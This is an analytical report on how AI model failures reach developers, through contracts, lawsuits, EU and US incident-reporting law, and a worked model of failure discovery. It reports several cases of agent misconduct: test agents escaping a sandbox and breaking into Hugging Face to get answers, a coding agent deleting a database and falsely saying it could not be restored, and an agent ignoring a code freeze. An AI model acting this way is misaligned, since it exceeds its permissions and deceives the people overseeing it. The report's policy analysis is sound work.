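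OpenAI's service terms of November 2026 make users responsible for what its agents do on their behalf and for supervising them. According to ConductAtlas, Google extended its use restrictions to AI agents in October 2026, and customers must now also cover claims that arise when an agent breaks those restrictions.

A decline in quality after an update usually costs the developer nothing unless customers leave. OpenAI has to tell customers if an update materially reduces what a service can do, and they then have five business days to decide whether to end the agreement. This requirement helps when OpenAI removes a feature on purpose, but it would do little about bugs like those Anthropic introduced in 2025, because a developer has to notice a decline before it can tell customers.

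Copied material is the only failure that the developers offer to pay for. If a model reproduces someone's protected text and the owner sues the customer, all three developers will in principle defend the customer. But OpenAI's protection for API output lapses if the customer ignored a relevant safety feature, changed the output, or combined it with other companies' products. Most integrators change the output or combine it with such products.

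Google Cloud expects customers to follow responsible AI practices in return for its protection. Its list of covered services includes Google's own models on Vertex, such as Gemini and Imagen, but not Claude, so an integrator that buys Claude there should check what Anthropic's terms cover.

### Clauses that encourage or discourage a report

A customer that wants a developer to take over a copyright claim must notify the developer promptly and help with the defence. If a delay harms the defence, the customer may lose some or all of the protection. Customers therefore have a reason to report copied text, and developers will usually hear about it. No comparable clause covers false answers or deleted files. Under all three sets of terms, feedback on the service is voluntary and the developer can use it without paying.

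Even a willing customer may send feedback that the developer can't fully use. The customer's comment that "the model drops exceptions from returns policies" is feedback, but the exchange that demonstrates the problem is customer content, so the limits on training apply to it. OpenAI's 2025 agreement rules out not only training but any use of that content to improve the services, unless the customer explicitly agrees. A customer that attaches a real exchange should state whether the developer may use it for testing, for training, or only to answer the ticket.

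The integrator also needs permission from its own customers. A sentence in the shop's contract could let the integrator send failed exchanges, with names removed, to its model supplier to get the fault fixed. Without it, the engineer has to ask the shop's lawyers for permission to share a failed exchange about a lamp, and will probably give up.

Anthropic's terms also let customers ask it to destroy confidential information they have sent, except for backups and anything it must keep by law. An integrator could therefore send a sensitive example, wait for the result and then ask Anthropic to delete the example.

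Other clauses also make it safer for integrators not to report failures. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer or its users have broken the usage rules, and some failures appear only in uses that are borderline under those rules. Google Cloud bans "High Risk Activities", which include any use where a failure could reasonably be expected to damage property. If an integrator's agent ruined a cold store full of vaccines, reporting it would give Google evidence that the integrator had put the agent to a banned use.

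Publicity restrictions may discourage customers from warning other integrators about a failure and naming the model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement barred both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission, and Google's terms restrict blog and social media posts about a customer's use of its services. Customers can still report failures to the developer privately.

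Disputes can also stay hidden from the public. OpenAI and Anthropic send them to arbitration, which is usually private. Google's standard terms send most American customers' disputes to the public courts in Santa Clara, but in parts of Asia and Latin America the terms require arbitration and make even its existence confidential.

A business with some bargaining power could ask for a clause saying that a good-faith report of a model failure isn't an admission of breach. The clause could also require the developer to reply within a set time, such as 20 working days, on whether it could reproduce the failure. The developer might reasonably exclude deliberate misuse. If it won't agree to reply at all, the customer's reports probably won't matter much to it.

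### Three lawsuits at different points in the chain

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so an injured outsider can sue whichever company seems responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt brought a claim against the airline, whose name was on the website. Moffatt had asked its chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused to refund the difference in fare.

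Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, disagreed. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and had no good reason to expect customers to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts.

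The decision doesn't identify a supplier of the chatbot, and the tribunal remarked that Air Canada had provided no information about what kind of system it was. The conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. Air Canada learned of the failure from an ordinary complaint rather than from the lawsuit. A year before the ruling, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot, and an employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. As far as the decision shows, the complaint didn't reach anyone outside the airline.

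The defendant in *Mobley v. Workday* sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was turned down each time. He sued in California in 2023, alleging that Workday's tools discriminated by race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly given it part of the decision to reject applicants.

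In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could join. That July the judge extended the action to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought, and told Workday to identify the employers that had switched on the relevant features. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate, and Workday denies that they do.

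The Workday lawsuit is useful for finding failures, whatever the outcome. A rejected applicant can't tell whether a person or a program made the decision, and each employer sees only its own applicants. Workday can compare results across employers, and the lawsuit gives it a strong reason to do so, but also a reason to do it through its lawyers so that the results stay confidential.

One court has let a claim proceed against a company further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used the app heavily. She also sued Google, alleging that its technology and staff had contributed to the models behind the app. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Conway treated the app as a product for the claims about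 its design, and held that Garcia's allegations were enough to pursue Google as the maker of a component.

In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle this case and several similar ones without disclosing the terms, so no court decided whether Google was liable. The companies were also unusually closely linked, since Character's founders had developed chatbots at Google and returned there in 2024. A developer that only sells API access to thousands of customers would have better arguments for staying out of such a case.

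### The EU's new product liability rules

European law will soon make it easier to bring claims against a component maker. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover older products. Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove that anyone was careless.

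The directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the injured person can claim against the product's maker, the component's maker, or both. A model that an integrator uses through an API appears to be a component, though courts have yet to confirm this.

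Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. Injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health, so the maker of a companion app could be liable if the app caused such harm. The directive doesn't cover the wrong refund, which is a purely financial loss. It also wouldn't cover the loss of the databases of Replit's and Cursor's customers, because they held business data.

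**Access to evidence.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets. Such an order could reveal system prompts, test results and internal reports that an integrator would not otherwise have shared.

The court presumes the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. When the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

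The presumptions give companies a reason to keep good logs, because a company with no record will struggle to rebut them. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has. Injured people generally have three years to bring a claim, so an integrator that deletes its logs after 30 days may have nothing to disclose when one arrives. A court may or may not hold the missing logs against the integrator.

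Component makers escape liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions. In a case like that of the 40-word limit, the developer would blame the integrator's system prompt, and the integrator would answer that the model failed six times out of 20 without it. Both would need the same experiment to support their claims, and it would be much easier to run in the week of the failure than two years later.

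Under the directive, a company can't use its terms to limit what it owes an injured person. Its terms may still decide which company bears the loss. An integrator that compensates a user can try to recover the money from the developer, but Anthropic's 12-month limit covers strict product liability as far as the law allows. So an integrator might bear most of the loss from a defect that both companies agree was in the model.

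### Whether liability brings failures to light

A company that expects to pay for failures has a reason to look for them, but it may not want anyone else to know what it finds. Which motive is stronger depends partly on how the law treats knowledge. Some American legal claims depend on what the defendant knew. In the Garcia case, one claim was that Google had knowingly helped Character, and the judge allowed it to proceed because the complaint described internal warnings at Google. Under such rules, an integrator's report can later be used to prove that the developer knew of a danger. A developer's lawyers may therefore prefer that reports go to support staff who ask few questions.

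The EU directive gives developers less to gain from not knowing about failures. A manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but its own ignorance is not a defence. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise from their updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety, while the product is under their control. A developer that hears about a failure early can repair it before it injures more people. The EU's AI Act adds separate pressures through fines and reporting duties.

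Settlements can conceal failures that a trial would expose. The families in the Character.AI cases had good reasons to settle, including a quicker end to a painful process. But a trial would probably have made public which warnings the companies had received and what they had done about them, and other makers of companion apps could have learned from that. A settlement could require the companies to publish a technical account of the failure without revealing the payment or the family's private life. Claimants' lawyers rarely have a reason to insist on this, so a regulator or judge would probably have to ask for it.

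The company that deals with the injured person probably learns more from liability than the model developer does. Air Canada had to pay, and Replit had to reassure its customers, so both had reasons to change their products. Under the standard terms, most of the cost never reaches the developer, so there is much less reason for anyone to send the developer evidence. The new directive could change this for injuries, but not for financial losses or damage to business data, which make up most of what goes wrong in enterprise deployments.

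A customer choosing an integrator can ask for the last ten failures it traced to the model, including when it fixed each one locally, when it told the developer, and what the developer replied. An integrator with no such list probably records every fault only as "fixed". If it has a list but no replies, it may be reporting to an address that nobody reads. The customer can check by asking for a ticket number and raising it with the developer directly.

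## Duties to report incidents to authorities

Contracts largely let customers decide whether to tell a developer about a model failure. Several laws require companies to report the most serious failures to a public authority, but their thresholds are high. None of the AI laws in the EU, California, New York or Illinois would require anyone to report the wrong refund answer. If an agent deletes a customer's database, an older data protection law is the one most likely to require a report.

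A regulator that receives a report can fine a company or take a product off the market, but a lasting fix still depends on the developer learning of the incident.

### The EU's chain for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for AI systems, meaning finished products, and another for the general-purpose models inside them. The first covers only systems that the Act treats as high-risk. Most of these are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit, education, policing and migration. The rest are regulated products, such as medical devices, or safety components of such products.

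In the Act, the "provider" of a system is the company that markets it under its own name. If an integrator builds a hiring tool on another company's model, the integrator is the tool's provider, and the employer that uses the tool is the "deployer".

Providers must report "serious incidents", in which the system directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
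- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies criticised these terms as vague (DLA Piper, 2025). The European Commission then tried to make them more precise in draft guidance (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), harm counts under the draft even if a person made the final decision, such as a doctor who relied on a misread scan. Damage to property must exceed 5% of the purchase price. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are serious and affect many people. According to the draft itself, the Act contains no duty to report lesser incidents (European Commission, 2025).

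Suppose an integrator starts selling a hiring tool in 2028, and on 1 March 2029 an employer discovers that the tool has been rejecting applicants from one ethnic group. (The case is invented.) The EU AI Act's *Article 73* and the draft guidance would then require these steps:

1. The employer immediately tells the integrator, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft takes "immediately" to mean within 24 hours. If the integrator doesn't answer within 24 hours, the employer has to take over its reporting duties.
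2. The integrator reports to the national authority as soon as it finds that the tool probably caused the harm, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death. It is two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries.
3. The integrator investigates, assesses the risk and corrects the fault.
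4. The authority acts within seven days of receiving the report and immediately informs the Commission.

These steps don't require anyone to tell the model's developer. The integrator may ask the developer for help, but it may not bother if a new system prompt solves the problem. The Commission could notice that hiring tools from three integrators, all built on the same model, had failed in the same way, but only if the reports named the model.

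Integrators usually like to fix a fault the same day, but Article 73 forbids them to alter the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless they inform the authorities first. The draft's examples of such changes, according to Freshfields, include replacing components and modifying log files. Integrators should save the system prompt, the model version and the failed exchanges before they change anything. They can send an incomplete first report and add the rest later.

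Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep any system logs they control for at least six months (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Evidence should therefore last longer than under many developers' standard terms. An employer whose supplier deletes everything after 30 days should check who holds the logs.

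A drill is the simplest way to test the reporting chain. On a Friday afternoon, the employer sends the integrator a report of an invented incident, clearly marked as a drill. If nobody replies by Saturday afternoon, the employer would have had to report a real incident itself, probably without knowing which model was involved.

### What the EU postponed in 2026

The hiring example is set in 2029 because many of these rules don't apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. The rules for hiring, credit and other sensitive uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, deployers' duties in Article 26 and the rules for suppliers in Article 25.

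Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the amendments neither change its text nor list it among the postponed provisions. Sources therefore disagree about when its reporting duty starts. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, providers of high-risk regulated products have had to report serious incidents since 2 August 2026, earlier than lawmakers originally planned. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty starts with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 and August 2028.

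The central bank's reading is probably the better one. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk aren't in force. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. It would be odd if a provider had to report incidents in 2026 under an Act that doesn't otherwise apply to its system. Still, no court has decided the question, and a cautious provider of a medical device might report incidents anyway.

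The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If an integrator first sells a hiring tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, it may never have to report incidents, even when it sells the same tool to new customers in 2030. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether replacing the model inside a product counts as a significant change of design, though it could completely change how the product fails. Buyers should ask when the product first went on sale and, if that was before the deadline, have the contract require incident reports.

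### What suppliers must tell one another

The amendments also changed Article 25, which deals with cooperation between companies in the supply chain. Under this article, a company that turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general office assistant to rank job applicants, becomes the provider. The original provider must cooperate closely with it, which includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and "failure modes", and giving access for testing.

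The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a clause is easy to add to standard terms, and it would leave the firm that adapts the assistant with no right to be told about known failures. That firm should check for the clause before it starts building.

Another part of Article 25 covers companies that supply a component of a high-risk system, and the amended text explicitly includes AI models. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Companies that break either part can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

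All this information goes from the developer to the integrator. An integrator that knows a model tends to drop exceptions from policies, for example, can test for that before launch. But Article 25 doesn't require the integrator to report new failures back. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to update their supply contracts to reflect the new duties. In the same update, an integrator and a developer could add a clause on reporting new failures to the developer, with a contact address and a deadline for a reply.

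### What model developers must report in the EU

Article 55 separately requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the Commission. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not postpone it.

A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumes that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, though it warns that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold. Under the Code, a first report is due within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.

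Measure 3.5 of the Code deals with monitoring after release. It suggests, among other methods:

- collecting feedback from end users
- offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms
- paying people who find flaws
- watching public forums and social media
- analysing logs in ways that protect privacy

Under the Code, a developer that sells its own products built on the model must monitor the model's behaviour in those products. The Code has no equivalent requirement for products that integrators build. A developer that follows the Code will therefore monitor its own consumer app and coding agent, but depend much more on outside reports for everything else.

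Measure 9.1 partly makes up for this by requiring developers to tell integrators, users and others which channels they can use to report serious incidents to the developer or the authorities. Developers should also check news and police reports, research papers and incident databases.

But the Code places no duty on the integrator to use those channels, and the developer's deadline starts only when it learns that its model was involved. A developer may only be able to report what others tell it. Suppose a bank's agent causes serious harm under zero data retention (ZDR). The developer may have an alert that gives a category and a severity, but not know that anyone was harmed unless the bank tells it.

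This gives developers an incentive to see less, because they then have fewer incidents to report. The Code's preamble warns that information about the causes of an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of it, and asks developers to document relevant information beforehand. In enterprise deployments, the customer holds much of that information. A business customer can judge how seriously a developer takes Measure 9.1 by looking for its incident form. If the only form asks for a link to a conversation in the consumer app, the developer hasn't thought about integrators.

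### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of "frontier" models, the most capable ones, to report "critical safety incidents". *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, by Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI (2026), explains that the three laws define these incidents identically.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers with over $500 million in annual revenue 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027.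 From 2028 it will require large developers to have annual independent audits, which might find failures that no customer reported. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this audit requirement as a first for a state.

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The minimum harm ranges from bodily injury to more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or damage above $1 billion. The fourth kind, in which a model deceives its developer, can require a report before anyone is hurt.

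An integrator that only buys access to a model has no duty to report under any of the three laws. In California, adapting the model with extra training wouldn't normally create a duty, because a company becomes a frontier developer only by using more than 10²⁶ calculations in training. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, so an integrator could report one voluntarily.

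### The Hugging Face breach as a test

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents had done it during a test of their hacking ability. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access. The agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers.

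Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report this failure, though few people would call it minor. Nobody was injured and the financial damage was limited, so only the rule on deception could have required a report. That rule applies only when an incident meets all of its several conditions.

| Condition | Why the breach might meet it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls | The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and used stolen answers | They may have used every available means without trying to hide it |
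| This happened outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | OpenAI was testing hacking in a closed setting, not attacks on real companies | It happened during a hacking test |
| It showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe | Autonomous hacking could do great damage | The actual harm was far from a catastrophe |

Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet. They also object that the laws require a report only if a model is already known to have been deceptive and to have increased the danger, which a developer often can't tell until someone has investigated.

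A mandatory report wouldn't have explained much either, because the laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders would need to know, including how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, how OpenAI detected the breach and how quickly it told those affected. Someone trying to reproduce an enterprise failure needs much the same information.

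The rule on deception is even less likely to apply in enterprise deployments, because the laws cover only deception that a model uses against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. An agent could mislead many business customers about what it had done to their files without meeting that condition. In the Replit case, for example, the agent falsely told Jason Lemkin, a customer, that the deleted data could not be restored.

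### The refund and the deleted database under each law

The table applies these laws and the GDPR to the shop's refund assistant and to a coding agent that deletes a company's live database, as in the PocketOS case. It assumes that all the laws are fully in force and that the companies operate where those laws apply.

| Law | Wrong refund answer | Deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | No report, because the assistant isn't high-risk | Normally no report, because a coding agent isn't high-risk |
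| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code | No report, because the harm is too small | The developer reports only if the harm is serious and it learns of the case |
| GDPR | No report, because no personal data is lost | The company responsible for the data reports, if the loss puts people at risk |
| California, New York and Illinois | No report | No report without injury or enormous damage |

Article 73 does not cover the refund assistant, even if it makes many mistakes. If a retailer's assistant wrongly denied legally required refunds in France, Spain and Poland, this might well be a widespread infringement, which has the shortest deadline in Article 73. But the duty to report applies only to high-risk systems, so the affected shoppers would have to complain.

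The amendments make it less likely that a coding agent counts as high-risk. A system that only automates work or makes it more convenient is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A tool that writes and runs code for a car rental company clearly doesn't qualify, but an agent that controls a water utility's pumps might.

The GDPR applies to the deleted database because it treats accidental loss of personal data as a breach, even if no outsider obtains the data. If a software company held bookings for European car rental firms and its agent deleted them, the company would have to tell those firms without undue delay. Each firm would normally have to notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours, unless the loss was unlikely to harm anyone. If the host restored everything within an hour, the firms would probably only have to record the breach internally.

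This is the only law in the table that requires an intermediary company to report an ordinary agent failure. The report goes to the owner of the data and a privacy regulator, who will ask about backups and access rights but have little reason to ask why the model used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

A more serious outcome would trigger other laws. If an agent deleted a hospital's medication records and a patient died as a result, the developer might have to report a loss of control under California law and a serious incident to the AI Office, provided it found out. The hospital would probably know within hours that the records were missing, but might take weeks to connect the death to the agent. The developer would depend on the hospital to learn both facts.

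### Incidents that the thresholds miss

To test reporting thresholds, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten incidents. The criteria include whether AI caused the harm, how severe it is, whether the incident resembles earlier ones, and whether it was a near miss. For each incident, the researchers asked which criterion would have triggered escalation and on what evidence, then changed some of the facts to see whether the result changed.

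Researchers tested their own criteria for escalating incidents on ten cases. Under these criteria, five would have been escalated, two would have led to a lesser alert and three would have been discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well for harm that builds up from many small cases. The sample is small, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might judge some of the incidents differently. Because the researchers designed the criteria themselves, the results show where such rules tend to fail, but not how many real incidents the EU's or California's rules would miss.

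In current laws, Gomez and colleagues found four features that lead to missed incidents:

- Most rules require confirmed harm, even when the danger is obvious earlier.
- They assess each incident separately.
- Some thresholds are too vague to test, and others are so high that moderate harm never reaches them.
- They look for single events, although some harm is continuous. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

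Assessing incidents separately is a particular problem for integrators' products. Suppose 300 integrators use the same model in their assistants, and a weakness in the model leads each assistant to wrongly promise 40 refunds of €50. Each integrator's assistant causes losses of €2,000, too little for any sensible law to require a report, but together they cause losses of €600,000. EU rules already require financial firms to add up computer incidents with the same root cause, and one of the reporting thresholds is a financial impact of €100,000. A similar rule for AI would cover these refunds, but only if somebody could tell that the 300 cases had the same cause. That would be difficult, because each integrator sees only 40 of the 12,000 errors and the developer may see none.

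Gomez and colleagues argue for compulsory reporting partly because developers hold most of the early evidence of danger and have the least incentive to share it. This describes consumer apps well but fits enterprise deployments less well, since customers under zero data retention (ZDR) or Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards hold the records themselves. A law that covers only developers would put the duty on a company that can't see the exchange. For such deployments, the law would have to require either that customers tell the developer about incidents or that the developer report what it can still measure.

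For continuous harm, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from finance. Banks expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed a set tolerance. A developer could similarly report a sudden rise in a known kind of failure. For example, a developer that normally receives 20 alerts about unintended destructive actions per million agent requests might set its tolerance at 30. If an update raised the rate to 44, it would have to report the change. This requires only counts, so it could work even where the developer keeps no text. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because otherwise each could choose a definition and a baseline that made its own model look stable.

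Other industries have been designing incident reporting systems for decades. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine such systems in safety-critical industries. Its framework covers, among other things, who reports to whom, whether near misses count, whether reporting is compulsory and whether reporters can remain anonymous. The paper also discusses voluntary channels, thresholds for compulsory reporting, and whether a regulator or another public body should receive the reports.

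American aviation separates collecting incident reports from enforcing the rules. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, and the regulator generally doesn't use those reports to punish unintentional violations. An integrator might be more willing to describe a near miss with a payment agent to a similar body than to a regulator or its own supplier. That body could remove the names, compare reports from many integrators and tell the developer what the reports had in common.

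### Objections to wider reporting duties

If every wrong answer counted as a reportable incident, authorities would receive more reports than they could investigate. The Code's chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. If 10,000 integrators each sent one report a month, an office of that size would receive 1,200 reports per employee per year, or about five per employee every working day.

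This is a strong argument against reporting small failures individually, but not against lower thresholds for rare and revealing failures. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on whether an incident changes what the government or the public understands about the risks. Reportable incidents would include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking ability and failures of safety measures, whether or not anyone was hurt. Less urgent cases could go into periodic reports that combine many incidents. A developer could then describe the dropped exceptions once, with a count, instead of forwarding 12,000 conversations.

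A useful incident report may reveal confidential information such as a system prompt, a security flaw or a customer's data. Companies may also fear that a plaintiff will use the report against them. The Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but that statement can't bind a court in a later lawsuit. Arnold and Llerena recommend clear confidentiality rules and the option of anonymous, combined reports. They also warn against too much secrecy, since some state laws restrict what agencies may share from developers' assessments of their internal use of models. If a report on a dangerous flaw stays in a state office, other companies with the same flaw can't protect themselves.

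Confidentiality between companies is harder to deal with than confidentiality towards the state. A bank may be willing to show its regulator an exchange that it would never show the model's developer. The regulator could then describe the failure to the developer without revealing the bank's name or data, but none of the laws discussed here requires this.

One event can require several reports. If a bank's credit-scoring system fails, the bank may already have to report the failure under financial rules, and if personal data leaks, the GDPR would also apply. Article 73 of the AI Act reduces this overlap. It covers only breaches of fundamental rights when another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on the provider of a system used for a sensitive purpose. A similar limit applies to medical devices. According to Freshfields, the draft reporting form also has a field for other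 reports on the same incident.

Companies still have to work out which rules are equivalent, and may have only two days to do it. A single form shared by the authorities would save work and could include the model's name and version. Without those details, a financial regulator and a privacy regulator could each receive a complete report on the same failing agent and not learn that a hundred other companies use its model in their products.

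Reporting duties can take engineers away from repairs and give companies less reason to look for failures. Arnold and Llerena accept the first problem for incidents still in progress and suggest a short notice first, with the details to follow, much as Article 73 already allows. They are more concerned that a duty to report the results of risk assessments will encourage companies to do fewer or weaker ones, so they propose minimum requirements for the assessments. The same reasoning applies to usage records. If a developer must report only the failures it knows about, the law also needs to specify how thoroughly it must look for them, and so far the monitoring methods listed in the Code are mostly suggestions.

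## Testing the case for enterprise-first release

Reporting laws cover so few failures that what a developer learns about its models still depends mainly on who uses them, and developers have some control over that. Both kinds of enterprise-first release sound more careful than releasing everything to everyone at once, but they may reduce harm without teaching the developer much about how its model fails.

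### Selling mainly to businesses

People who use a model in their own profession are well placed to notice its mistakes. A tax adviser will spot a wrong threshold that most people would copy onto the form. Many firms also run their own tests. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Claude Fable 5, the trading firm IMC tested the model separately on factual lookup, conceptual reasoning, root-cause analysis and expected-value analysis. If a model does badly on one of these, the developer knows which ability to investigate first.

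IMC found that Fable 5 did very well "nearly across the board". An engineer would most want to know the exceptions, but a launch announcement isn't a suitable place to list them. Such comments are good evidence that business customers can test a model carefully, but they don't show that those customers report the failures they find.

Businesses also pay for correct work, while a free app may depend on holding people's attention, which can reward a model for pleasing its users. Users liked OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update before OpenAI withdrew it. But the two markets overlap more than this suggests. Consumers cancel paid subscriptions when the answers get worse, and some integrators, such as makers of companion apps, also depend on attention. And businesses care mainly about the mistakes that cost them money.

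This policy gives the developer a narrower view of what its model does. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI analysis from September 2025 in which 70% of consumer ChatGPT use was unrelated to work. By contrast, software engineering accounted for almost half of the API tool calls in Anthropic's study of agents. A developer with only business customers might know a lot about how its model breaks code but very little about how it answers someone who believes the neighbours are spying on them.

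Any integrator can build a companion app on the API, so a developer needs to know how its model fails as a companion even if it releases the model to enterprises first. The failures in such an app would occur in conversations the developer doesn't have. The developer could forbid companion apps, but it would still have to find out whether customers complied. It can also read less of what business customers send than of what consumers send, and the settings introduced after the retention dispute leave even more of that data with the customer.

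### Ten thousand failures on each route

To see which of these differences matter most, suppose a model fails 10,000 times in the developer's consumer app and 10,000 times in products that integrators built on it. All percentages in this example are assumptions.

| | Consumer app | Integrators' products |
|---|---|---|
| Records that the developer can read | 60% | 5% |
| Readable records that it samples | 1% | 1% |
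| Failures in the sample that it detects | 50% | 50% |
| **Failures it finds by searching** | **30** | **2.5** |
| Failures that somebody notices | 20% | 50% |
| Noticed failures that people report | 0.5%, to the developer | 10%, to the integrator |
| Reports that the integrator passes on | Not needed | 5% |
| **Failures it hears about from others** | **10** | **25** |
| **Total** | **40** | **27.5** |

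The developer learns of less than half a percent of the failures on either route. It learns of slightly more through the consumer app, but that result depends on the share of reports that integrators pass on. If they passed on 20% of the reports they received, the developer would hear about 100 failures from them, bringing the total for the integrators' products to 102.5, compared with 40 for the consumer app.

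To find the point where the two routes are equal, let *s* be the share of readable records that the developer samples and *f* the share of reports that integrators pass on. With the other assumptions unchanged, the totals are

consumer app: 3,000*s* + 10

integrators' products: 250*s* + 500*f*

and they are equal when *f* = 0.02 + 5.5*s*. If the developer samples 1% of its records, integrators have to pass on 7.5% of reports to draw level. If it samples 10%, they have to pass on 57%. Once it samples more than about 18%, the consumer app leads even if integrators pass on everything they hear.

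A developer can raise *s* on its own by paying for more computing, but to raise *f* it has to persuade many other companies to report failures that they can patch locally. So the consumer app's advantage will probably grow as automated reading gets cheaper.

That holds only for failures a grading model can recognise. Without a shop's refund rules, the model might detect 5% of wrong refund answers instead of 50%. At the original 1% sampling rate, searching the consumer records would then find three failures instead of 30. The total number of failures found would be 13 for the consumer app and about 25 for the integrators' products, even if integrators still passed on only 5% of reports.

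A deleted database and a bad recipe also count the same in the totals. One report of an agent that ignored a code freeze could be more useful to a safety team than all 40 from the consumer app. The reports vary in detail, since an integrator might send a full test case or a single sentence from its support desk. 40 reports may also all describe the same weakness.

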